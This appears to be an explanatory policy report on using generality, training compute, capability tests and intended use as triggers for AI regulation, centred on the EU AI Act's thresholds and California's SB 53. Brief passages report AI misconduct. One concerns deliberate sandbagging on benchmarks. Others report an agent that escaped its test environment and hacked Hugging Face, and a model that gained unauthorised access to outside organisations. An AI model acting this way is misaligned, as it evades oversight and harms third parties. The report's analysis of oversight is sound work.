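# Is generality a useful variable for regulating and evaluating AI risk?

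## What generality means and what a regulatory trigger does

Developers release far more artificial intelligence (AI) models than any authority could examine, and most could do little harm, so a law or a company's safety policy needs a rule for picking out the few that warrant a closer look. A trigger is the property that brings a legal obligation or extra scrutiny into force. It may be a property of the model, of the company that built it or of the way people use it.

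Generality, the breadth of distinct tasks a model can perform competently, is one possible regulatory trigger. The EU AI Act of 2024 uses it to define a class of regulated models, "general-purpose AI models", and uses the amount of computation spent on training to identify an upper tier with heavier duties. Other laws and policies rely mainly on computation, tests of what a model can do, or where people use it. Much of the concern behind these rules is about dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could cause or enable severe harm, such as substantial help with a biological weapon or an autonomous cyberattack. Generality is useful as a trigger to the extent that it helps regulators identify models with such abilities better, earlier or more cheaply than the alternatives do.

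### Models, systems and tasks

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 legal, technical and policy documents for definitions, found them inconsistent, and proposed their own for present-day neural networks. Under their definitions, an AI model consists of parameters, which are numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts, and an architecture, which specifies how those numbers turn an input into an output. An AI system is one or more models plus an interface and whatever else connects them to the world. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that once ran on the model GPT-3.5. Standing instructions to the model and a database it can search are also part of the system. An AI agent, which typically combines a model with memory and tools, is a system too. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, also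 usually classes agents as systems, because they have an interface.

The boundary affects who has a duty and whether a remedy fixes the problem. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5, then allowed the service to return after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that the data may have remained in the model, where a remedy aimed at the service could not remove it. Capabilities pose the same difficulty, since every system built on a model inherits the capabilities the model acquired in training.

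Models also differ in what their developers trained them to do. The developer of a task-specific model starts from a defined task. For credit scoring, the developer collects past loan applications, labels each with whether the borrower repaid, and adjusts the model's parameters until its predictions match the labels. General-purpose models come from self-supervised training, which *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes as perhaps their most distinctive feature. The training program hides a word in a text, the model predicts it, and the program compares the prediction with the real word and adjusts the parameters. Nobody has to label the text, so the process can run over trillions of words.

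The hidden word might be the result of a sum, the verb at the end of a German sentence, the name of a reagent or a command in a computer program. Prediction errors keep falling only if the model's parameters encode something about arithmetic, German, chemistry and code. A user can later draw on the resulting internal representation to summarise a contract, although no one set that task in training. Wang and colleagues attribute the breadth of these models to this representation, but leave open whether it amounts to a grasp of meaning.

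A model's generality also depends on its training data. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which documents a family of language models, reports a mix of roughly half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in many languages. After this first stage, called pre-training, Meta tuned the models to follow instructions and strengthened particular skills such as coding. Self-supervision on narrower data, such as weather records, could produce a specialist, so the training method alone does not determine whether a model is general.

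### Breadth, height and danger

Generality is the breadth of tasks a model can do, while general capability is how well it performs on hard tasks overall. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe an earlier scheme by Morris and colleagues that grades the two separately. It rates AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, near the top for performance but classifies it as narrow. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that the scheme had only two levels of breadth, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they proposed five levels based on the number and diversity of tasks an agent masters.

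*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) defines generality differently, as comprehensive success on tasks up to some level of difficulty, because any agent with limited resources must fail at some tasks. If two models each solve 50 of the same 100 tasks, and one solves the 50 easiest while the other solves a mix of easy and hard ones, the first is more general. A weak model can therefore be very general if it reliably solves the easy tasks.

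Dangerous capability is a third property, and it can come apart from both. The invented models below show the combinations that matter for regulation.

| Invented model | Breadth | Height | Dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household assistant: writes letters, translates menus, helps with school homework | Wide | Low | No |
| Research assistant: does expert work in most sciences and can break into well-defended networks | Wide | High | Yes |
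| Filtered assistant: equally strong in most fields, but its developer removed virology and hacking from the training data, and it fails tests in both | Wide | High | No |
| Speech transcriber: more accurate than professional typists, and does nothing else | Narrow | High in one task | No |
| Virus designer: proposes changes that would make a pathogen spread more easily, and cannot write a sentence | Narrow | High in one field | Yes |

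A trigger based on generality covers all three assistants, two of which are harmless, but misses the virus designer. A trigger based on general capability would exclude the household assistant. It would still miss the virus designer, which cannot write a sentence and so would score badly on any average across fields.

How much this matters depends on whether anything like the virus designer exists. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, treat help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control as risks that narrow systems do not pose. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) casts doubt on that assumption. It argues that ESM3, an existing biology model, belongs in the AI Act's upper tier, where biological weapons are among the core concerns. Whether ESM3 qualifies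 is uncertain because the Act requires "significant generality" without defining it, and breadth within a single science may or may not count.

No definition can avoid that problem entirely, because the number of distinct tasks depends on how finely one divides them. A lawyer might count predicting a protein's shape, its function and the effect of a mutation as one task, while a biochemist might count three. Many governments have avoided the question. Schwab and colleagues collected 52 legal and policy definitions of general-purpose AI or its subclasses, and just over two thirds did not mention the ability to perform a variety of tasks. Many instead described the kinds of content a model produces.

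### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second. Running one at that rate for a week comes to about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

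An estimate does not require access to the chips. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked one out from the structure of the model. Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so producing a prediction costs about 2N operations in a model with N parameters. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much, or 4N. That makes 6N per token, and for D training tokens:

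training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta reports the same figure. A single A100 running at full speed would need about 3,800 years to do that much computation. The total is nearly four times the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold above which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in the upper tier.

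The formula suits dense models, in which every parameter is used for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so N should be the number active per token, as in the estimates in *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data. For a model with 400 billion parameters of which 40 billion are active, using the full count would overstate compute tenfold. Developers can also estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed and the share of that speed the chips achieved. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow either method and accept an error of 30%. That margin puts Llama 3.1 405B between about 2.7 and 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, entirely above the threshold, but a model estimated at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP could fall on either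 side of it.

### Proxies, errors and gaming

Lawmakers care about severe harm but cannot measure it before it happens, so they write rules around a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from older fields. American product-safety law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, and American banking law subjects banks with at least $250 billion in assets to closer supervision. The lead limit is very closely tied to the harm. The asset figure is a less direct proxy, since a large bank may be sound and a smaller one reckless, but supervisors can read it from a balance sheet.

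Compute is even less directly related to risk. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with loss (the model's average error in prediction), loss with capability, and capability with risk. Each link is imperfect, so the relationship weakens along the chain. For example, if each correlation were 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the correlation between compute and risk in a simple linear model would be 0.8³, or about 0.51. Heim and Koessler consider compute a very crude proxy for risk and defend it only as a first filter.

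Any cut-off on a proxy will produce some false positives, which bring in harmless models, and some false negatives, which leave dangerous models unexamined. The speech transcriber could easily become a false positive, because the Commission's guidelines need an exception to exclude a transcription model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times their indicative threshold for general-purpose models. A false positive creates unnecessary legal work, paperwork and testing for the developer and takes up the authority's staff time, while a false negative exposes the public to harm.

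The second kind of error can be far more expensive. If an evaluation costs €2 million and would avert a €10 billion disaster, it pays for itself wherever the chance of that disaster exceeds 1 in 5,000. This favours a broad trigger for cheap duties, such as notifying an authority or running a test, but gives much less support to one for costly measures, such as a ban on release. Heim and Koessler similarly argue that crude proxies should trigger only light, provisional duties, and that heavier duties need a measure closer to the risk.

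Proxies also tend to become less reliable once people have a reason to influence them, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Exam results, for example, are a worse measure of learning when teachers drill pupils for the exam. In AI regulation, developers often have an incentive to make a model look weaker or narrower than it is. Heim and Koessler note that a developer might adjust a benchmark score to avoid regulation without giving up much real ability. Such deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging.

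They think compute is harder to game because less compute generally means a weaker model if the architecture and training method stay the same. But developers can change the method, for example by using distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used to train the stronger model need not count toward the smaller model's total. A capable model can therefore have a modest compute figure, even if its developer chose distillation only to save money.

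### Four kinds of trigger and four tests

Most proposed triggers fall into one of four types. A generality trigger applies to models that can competently perform many distinct tasks. A compute trigger applies once training exceeds a set number of operations. A capability-evaluation trigger applies when a model reaches a set result on a test of a capability such as finding software vulnerabilities. A deployment trigger depends on how many people use a model, where, and for what purpose. Bommasani and colleagues also consider the size of the developer but caution against generic measures such as headcount, since small companies can build influential and potentially risky models.

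The families can be compared by whether the trigger tracks dangerous capability, when anyone can know whether a model meets it, what it costs to measure, and how a developer can game it.

What a law can require depends on when its trigger can be measured. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but it can get test results only once it has a trained model and user numbers only after release. Bommasani and colleagues observe that a rule about handling training data is hard to apply if the developer learns only after release that the rule covers its model.

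The effort required differs just as widely. The compute estimate above took one line of multiplication. A capability evaluation needs specialists and careful elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and tuning that bring out a model's full ability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can help a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, so a quick test of the model without them may miss much of what it can do.

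How easily developers can game a trigger depends partly on who checks whether it applies. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that a rule may achieve little if companies alone decide whether it applies to them. Outsiders can repeat a capability test if they have access to the model, and cloud providers can confirm how much computing power a developer used without seeing its data or designs. Generality is harder to check because regulators have no agreed test for it. The Commission's guidelines use training compute and the type of output a model produces as indicative signs of generality, so the EU's generality trigger is, in practice, partly a compute trigger.

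## How the EU AI Act combines generality, compute and use

Chapter V of the AI Act covers general-purpose models and places heavier duties on the upper tier. The Act's high-risk rules cover systems according to their intended use, whatever model they run on. A single product can fall under both sets of rules, and a narrow model can fall outside both even if it is dangerous.

The use-based rules came first. According to the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025), the Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by level of risk. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, later added the chapter on general-purpose models.

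### The definition in Article 3(63)

*General-purpose AI models*, a guide from the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's regulator for network industries, divides the definition of a general-purpose AI model into four parts.

The opening part covers any AI model, "including where" its developer trained it on a large amount of data with self-supervision at scale, so self-supervision is an example and not a condition. Recital 97 also mentions reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, as a typical method. A developer therefore cannot avoid the category just by using a different training method.

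Next, the model must display "significant generality", which the Act leaves undefined.

The definition also requires that the model can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and that others can integrate it into a variety of downstream systems. This applies whether the provider offers the model online, as a download or as a physical copy. (A provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name.) The word "competently" adds a minimum level of performance, so a model that attempts many tasks but gets most of them wrong should not qualify. But the Act does not set that level or say when tasks count as distinct.

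The last part excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. Article 2(6) separately exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. That exemption could matter for specialised biology models, whose users are mostly scientists.

The recitals, which explain the Act but are not binding, come closer to a test of generality. Under recital 98, a model with at least a billion parameters should count as significantly general if its developer trained it on a large amount of data with self-supervision at scale. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example, because they can produce text, audio, images or video for many purposes. The recitals use a model's size and the kind of output it produces as easier substitutes for assessing what it can do.

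A provider whose model meets the definition must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give a version of it to companies that build on the model. It must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. Those who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation and representation duties, unless the model is in the upper tier. None of these duties requires a test for dangerous capabilities, so a false positive at this level places a fairly light burden on the provider.

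### The 10²³ FLOP criterion

The European Commission decided that it could not draw up a precise list of tasks that a general-purpose model must be able to perform, and it wanted a condition that smaller companies could check easily. Its guidelines therefore set an "indicative criterion", which a model meets if its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language (including speech and computer code), images from text or video from text.

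The Commission uses the output requirement as a proxy for breadth. It reasons that a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other type of output brings such a wide range of abilities. It also includes image and video generators because they can make many kinds of picture, which is a weaker reason. A model for playing chess or predicting the weather does not meet the criterion, even at 10²⁴ FLOP. By the same reasoning, a model that outputs only protein structures would not meet it either, whatever its compute.

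A model that meets the criterion is still not general-purpose if it lacks significant generality or cannot do a wide range of tasks, and a model that falls short of the criterion is general-purpose if it has both qualities. The guidelines illustrate the first exception with six specialised models, each trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, including a speech transcriber and a music generator, but they give no example of the second. One of the six sharpens existing images rather than generating images from text, so it is unclear why the Commission treats it as meeting the criterion.

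Generality thus decides the classification, but the provider judges whether its model is general enough. A company with a versatile model below 10²³ FLOP has little reason to declare that the exception applies, and the authority may not know that the model exists. The guidelines also do not bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, although the Commission will base its enforcement on its own interpretation.

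The European Commission first proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final versions. The draft also treated the criterion as a rebuttable presumption, so a model that met it would have counted as general-purpose unless the provider showed otherwise. In a footnote, the Commission explained that it raised the threshold tenfold because it had dropped several of its original reference models as unrepresentative. Those models fell below 10²³ FLOP, but academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research. The Commission did not report finding that models below 10²³ FLOP can do fewer tasks.

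Even the higher threshold covers many models. In July 2025, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks training compute, had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP. Another 126 might also be above it.

### Does 10²³ FLOP fit a billion parameters?

The European Commission justifies the figure as the compute typically used to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. The formula from the previous section, solved for the number of training tokens, gives:

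D ≈ 10²³ / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³ tokens

A billion-parameter model reaches the threshold only if its developer trains it on about 17 trillion tokens, or some 17,000 per parameter. That is very heavy training for its size. Meta pre-trained a model 405 times as large on fewer tokens, 15.6 trillion, or about 39 per parameter.

Some developers do. The guidelines list eight unnamed reference models, and for six of them the Commission gives both parameters and tokens:

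| Reference model | Parameters | Training tokens | Commission's estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² |
| C | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| D | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| E | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| F | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion | 1.8 × 10²³ |
| G | 2.6 billion | 10 trillion | 1.5 × 10²³ |

So 17 trillion tokens is realistic for a recent small model, but not all such models are trained on that many. Model A has nearly four times the parameter count given in recital 98 but is still below the threshold.

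The remaining two models have about a billion parameters each, and the Commission estimated their compute from chip hours. The estimates are about 10²³ FLOP for one, which generates images, and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP for model H, a language model. The figure for model H looks too high because, at six operations per parameter per token, it would imply roughly 110 trillion training tokens, three times the largest amount in the table. The Commission assumed that the chips ran at half their peak speed, and a slower speed would lower the estimate.

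The recital and the compute criterion can give different results for the same model. Training a billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, which is above the draft threshold but only about an eighth of the final one. Recital 98 would still suggest that the model is general, provided that 2 trillion tokens count as a large amount of data.

Model G raises a different difficulty because its developer had only 61 billion tokens of text and trained the model on them 164 times. Each pass added the same amount to the training compute, but the later passes introduced no new subjects.

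### The upper tier

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model belongs in the upper tier if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission confirms that this standard is not fixed. As developers release stronger models, an older model may no longer be among the most advanced, even though it is no less dangerous than before.

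Article 51(2) adds a fixed threshold to that moving standard. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Unlike the 10²³ figure, this threshold is in the Act itself.

The two thresholds also cover different compute. For the lower one, a provider counts only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters. For the upper one, it must also count compute used for tasks such as generating private synthetic data, which is training material that another model wrote. If the provider generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. It does not count compute used for evaluations, failed experiments or training separate reward models, which score answers during training.

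The guidelines also exclude compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because nobody can reliably tell such data from other public data. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and uses another 2 × 10²⁴ to generate training text. If the text stays private, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ and the presumption applies. Publishing the text would lower the total to 9 × 10²⁴ and remove the presumption, although the model would be the same.

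Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that the model will meet it. Providers have to reserve chips in advance for large training runs, so the Commission expects them to estimate their compute before the main run begins, and to notify it then if the estimate exceeds the threshold. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold has to keep tracking the model's total compute, because later training may push it above the threshold.

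The provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof and should support its argument with benchmark scores or forecasts of them, which gives the provider a reason to make the model look weak. The upper-tier duties continue while the Commission decides and end if it accepts the argument, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

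A provider cannot leave the tier by pointing to safeguards, such as a filter that blocks questions about weapons, though they can count towards its duty to reduce risk. It is less clear whether the filtered assistant in the previous section, whose developer removed virology and hacking from the training data, could leave the tier. The Commission might regard the missing knowledge as a characteristic of the model or as a safeguard.

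The Commission can add a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP to the tier by designating it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It must first find, using the criteria in Annex XIII, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the leading models. It could designate a strong model that used less compute because it was distilled. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

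The presumption and designation both apply only to general-purpose models, so neither can cover a narrow model, whatever its compute or capabilities. Article 3(65) also defines systemic risk as specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The Commission could not use either route for the virus-design model in the previous section, which cannot write a sentence, even if its developer had used 10²⁶ FLOP to train it.

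For models in this tier, Article 55 requires providers to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack. In practice, whether a provider must evaluate a model's capabilities depends on compute. Heim and Koessler recommend a similar use of compute, as a first filter, but under the Act the other duties also apply before the test results are known.

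### High-risk rules follow the use

An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its intended purpose appears on a list in Annex III, which includes recruitment, credit scoring, law enforcement and border control. The classification does not depend on the breadth of the underlying model or the compute used to train it. A small statistical model trained on a laptop can be high-risk if a bank uses it to decide who gets a loan, but a similar model would not be if a library used it to predict which books its readers will borrow.

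"Intended purpose" means the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider therefore knows early whether the rules apply, and the authority can check by reading documents. But the provider writes those documents, so it can describe a product in a way that keeps it off the list. As a partial remedy, the Act requires a provider to register a system in an EU database even if the provider concludes that the system is not high-risk despite its use being on the list.

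A use-based rule is poorly suited to abilities that nobody intends to sell. No company markets a chatbot for designing pathogens, so the ability to design them would not make a chatbot high-risk. The chapter on general-purpose models partly fills this gap, because its duties apply to the model before anyone has chosen a use for it.

### Three models under the tests

The speech transcriber below comes from the Commission's examples, and the small language model has the size and training data of reference model A. The frontier model is invented, and the small model's ability to translate, summarise, answer questions and write simple code is an assumption.

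| | Speech transcriber | Small language model | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 10²⁴ | 7.5 × 10²² | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Can generate language | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meets the indicative criterion | Yes | No | Yes |
| Competent at a wide range of tasks | No | Yes | Yes |
| General-purpose model | No | Yes, by exception | Yes |
| Presumed to be in the upper tier | No | No | Yes |

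The transcriber was trained with more than ten times as much compute as the small language model, but only the language model is general-purpose. Chapter V would not apply to the transcriber even if it were trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If a company built the transcriber into software that scores job applicants on their recorded interviews, the software would be a high-risk system, and the company would have duties for the software, not the model.

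Whether the small language model is classified correctly depends on its provider's honesty. A provider that checks only the criterion will conclude that it has no duties. To reach the right answer, the provider has to read the vague definition in Article 3(63) and decide that its own product meets it.

The frontier model is easy to classify because its compute is thirty times the upper threshold. Classifying the other two by compute alone gives the wrong result, but they are deliberately hard cases and do not show how often the criterion fails.

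### Modified models and the one-third rule

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that trains an existing model further becomes the provider of a new model only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original model's training.

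For Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company would have to train all the parameters on some 5.2 trillion more tokens to get there. Fine-tuning, which is a short round of further training, usually takes far less. At 10 billion tokens it would use:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × 10¹⁰ ≈ 2.4 × 10²² FLOP

This is about 1/500 of the amount that would make the company a provider. The result would be the same whether the 10 billion tokens taught the model to write better legal letters or to plan cyberattacks. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold, and its *General FAQ* presents this as a benefit because most developers can adapt models without taking on providers' duties.

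Because the rule is relative, it can also exempt very large amounts of training. A company that used 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify the Llama model would stay just below the one-third limit. If it had used the same compute to train a general-purpose model from scratch, it would have exceeded the 10²⁵ threshold and had to notify the Commission. If two companies modified the model in turn, each could apparently stay under the limit even if their combined training exceeded it.

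If a company does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, the guidelines set the limit at a third of the relevant threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for an upper-tier model and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other general-purpose model. For the Llama model, this substitute is about a quarter of the true limit, so a company could become a provider because it lacked information.

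A modifier that crosses the threshold has basic-level duties only for its own changes, such as documenting them and the new training data. If the original model was in the upper tier, the modified model is presumed to belong there too, and the modifier takes on the upper-tier duties.

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service, has published a proposal to measure how much a modification changes a model's behaviour instead of how much computing it takes. This is closer to the legal question of whether the model has changed significantly. The comparison would have to include scores on individual subjects, because a model's potential for harm may change even if its average score doesn't. For example, a model could solve 70 of 100 test questions both before and after fine-tuning, but lose ten on history and gain ten on virology.

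Such a test could catch fine-tuning that uses little compute, which the one-third rule misses. It would also take more work, because every modifier would have to run it, and somebody would have to choose the questions and decide how large a change is significant. A modifier that chose its own questions could avoid the subjects in which it had trained the model.

### The 2026 amendment and the first enforcement

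In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act, shows new bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and a weaker duty on companies to train their staff in AI. The amendments made only small procedural changes to Chapter V and did not change the definitions of a general-purpose model and high-impact capabilities, or the 10²⁵ threshold.

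The largest change was to the timetable for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament, the rules for the uses in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Delays in writing technical standards were one reason. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), who criticises the Act as overregulation in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes mostly cosmetic and argues that the EU has only gained time. However, the delay does affect the balance between the Act's triggers, because the Commission can enforce the duties that depend on generality and compute before the main duties that depend on use begin to apply in December 2027.

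The duties for general-purpose models started on 2 August 2025, and providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before that date into compliance. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models and order corrective measures, including a recall. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The unit that evaluates models is small, with a staff of 36 according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

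The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mätzler adds that providers with upper-tier models received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. The Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web reports in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) that there were more than 30 recipients and two sets of requests, one on safety and one on copyright and transparency.

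Incidents have also drawn the AI Office's attention. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office questioned OpenAI about an agent that escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The office also questioned Anthropic about a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. It questioned the two companies after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The classification by compute had not alerted the EU to the OpenAI incident. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report from a Chinese business news service, says that Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

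Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2(8) may exclude them, because it exempts the testing of a model before its release. But under the guidelines, the duty to report serious incidents includes cyberattacks related to a model. In September, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

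### The dispute over 10²⁵ FLOP

The upper threshold had not changed by 30 July 2026, the date of Osborne Clarke's text. Under Article 51(3), the Commission can revise it without a new law, through a delegated act (a form of secondary legislation), when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art.

Governments and experts have pushed for a higher threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarised an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year and said that work on the other criteria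 for systemic risk had been set aside. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change, and expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months.

Reports conflict on how many models already exceed the threshold. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) gives a second-hand figure of more than 30 in May 2026, while Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reported 12 in Epoch AI's database in April. One month of releases is unlikely to explain the difference, so the two sources probably counted differently. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of upper-tier models and keep it up to date, subject to trade secrets.

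The case for a higher threshold is strongest if the upper tier is meant to cover the leading models, as the definition of high-impact capabilities implies. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP was near the frontier in 2023 but no longer is. Keeping it in the tier takes up a small evaluation unit's time and requires its provider to rebut a presumption of high-impact capabilities that has become weak.

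The case for keeping the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP is that a model able to help with a biological weapon does not become safer when a stronger model comes out. Better training methods also reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, so models below a fixed threshold become more capable each year, and a higher threshold would exclude even more capable ones. Raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP would remove the presumption from the Llama model, which was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵. The Commission could still designate such a model, but it would have to justify the designation itself, whereas the presumption puts the burden on the provider.

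## The triggers other jurisdictions chose

California, New York and South Korea all set their compute thresholds at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure for the upper tier. The number first appeared in an American executive order that is no longer in force.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, calls it the first living example of a compute threshold. Companies had to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including how they protected the models and how the models performed in safety tests. The order named three dangers: help for non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, powerful cyberattacks, and models that evade human control.

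For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as gene and protein sequences, reporting began at 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. This lower threshold could have covered a narrow model, like the hypothetical virus designer, trained with too little compute to reach the general one. The EU also uses 10²³ operations, but only as a sign of generality. A threshold for one kind of data avoids the need to judge a model's breadth, but it requires the government to know in advance which kinds of data are dangerous.

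President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025, so it lasted less than 15 months. California and New York later adopted the general threshold but not the biological one.

### California: compute and revenue

Governor Newsom of California signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first American statute on the safety of frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones, according to *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

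The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets three conditions, each narrower than the last:

1. The model is a "foundation model". Its developer trained it on a broad data set and designed it for "generality of output", and it is adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks.
2. Its training took more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, which makes it a "frontier model" and its developer a "frontier developer".
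3. The developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, which makes it a "large frontier developer".

California's trigger therefore also includes generality. The EU's definition concerns the generality a model displays, while California's concerns what the developer designed it for, which an authority could look for in the company's own documents. The statute does not define "generality of output" either. The condition probably excludes very few models today, because most models trained on the scale of 10²⁶ operations are general, but it could exclude a very large specialist model.

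Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses and the languages it supports. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk. It may not retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments for each new model. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

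Revenue is easy to check but a poor guide to what a company can build. Suppose a start-up raises $3 billion from investors, earns $20 million and trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The start-up would have to publish the model's release date but not an assessment of whether the model could help someone make a weapon. It would also not face the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which applies only to large developers.

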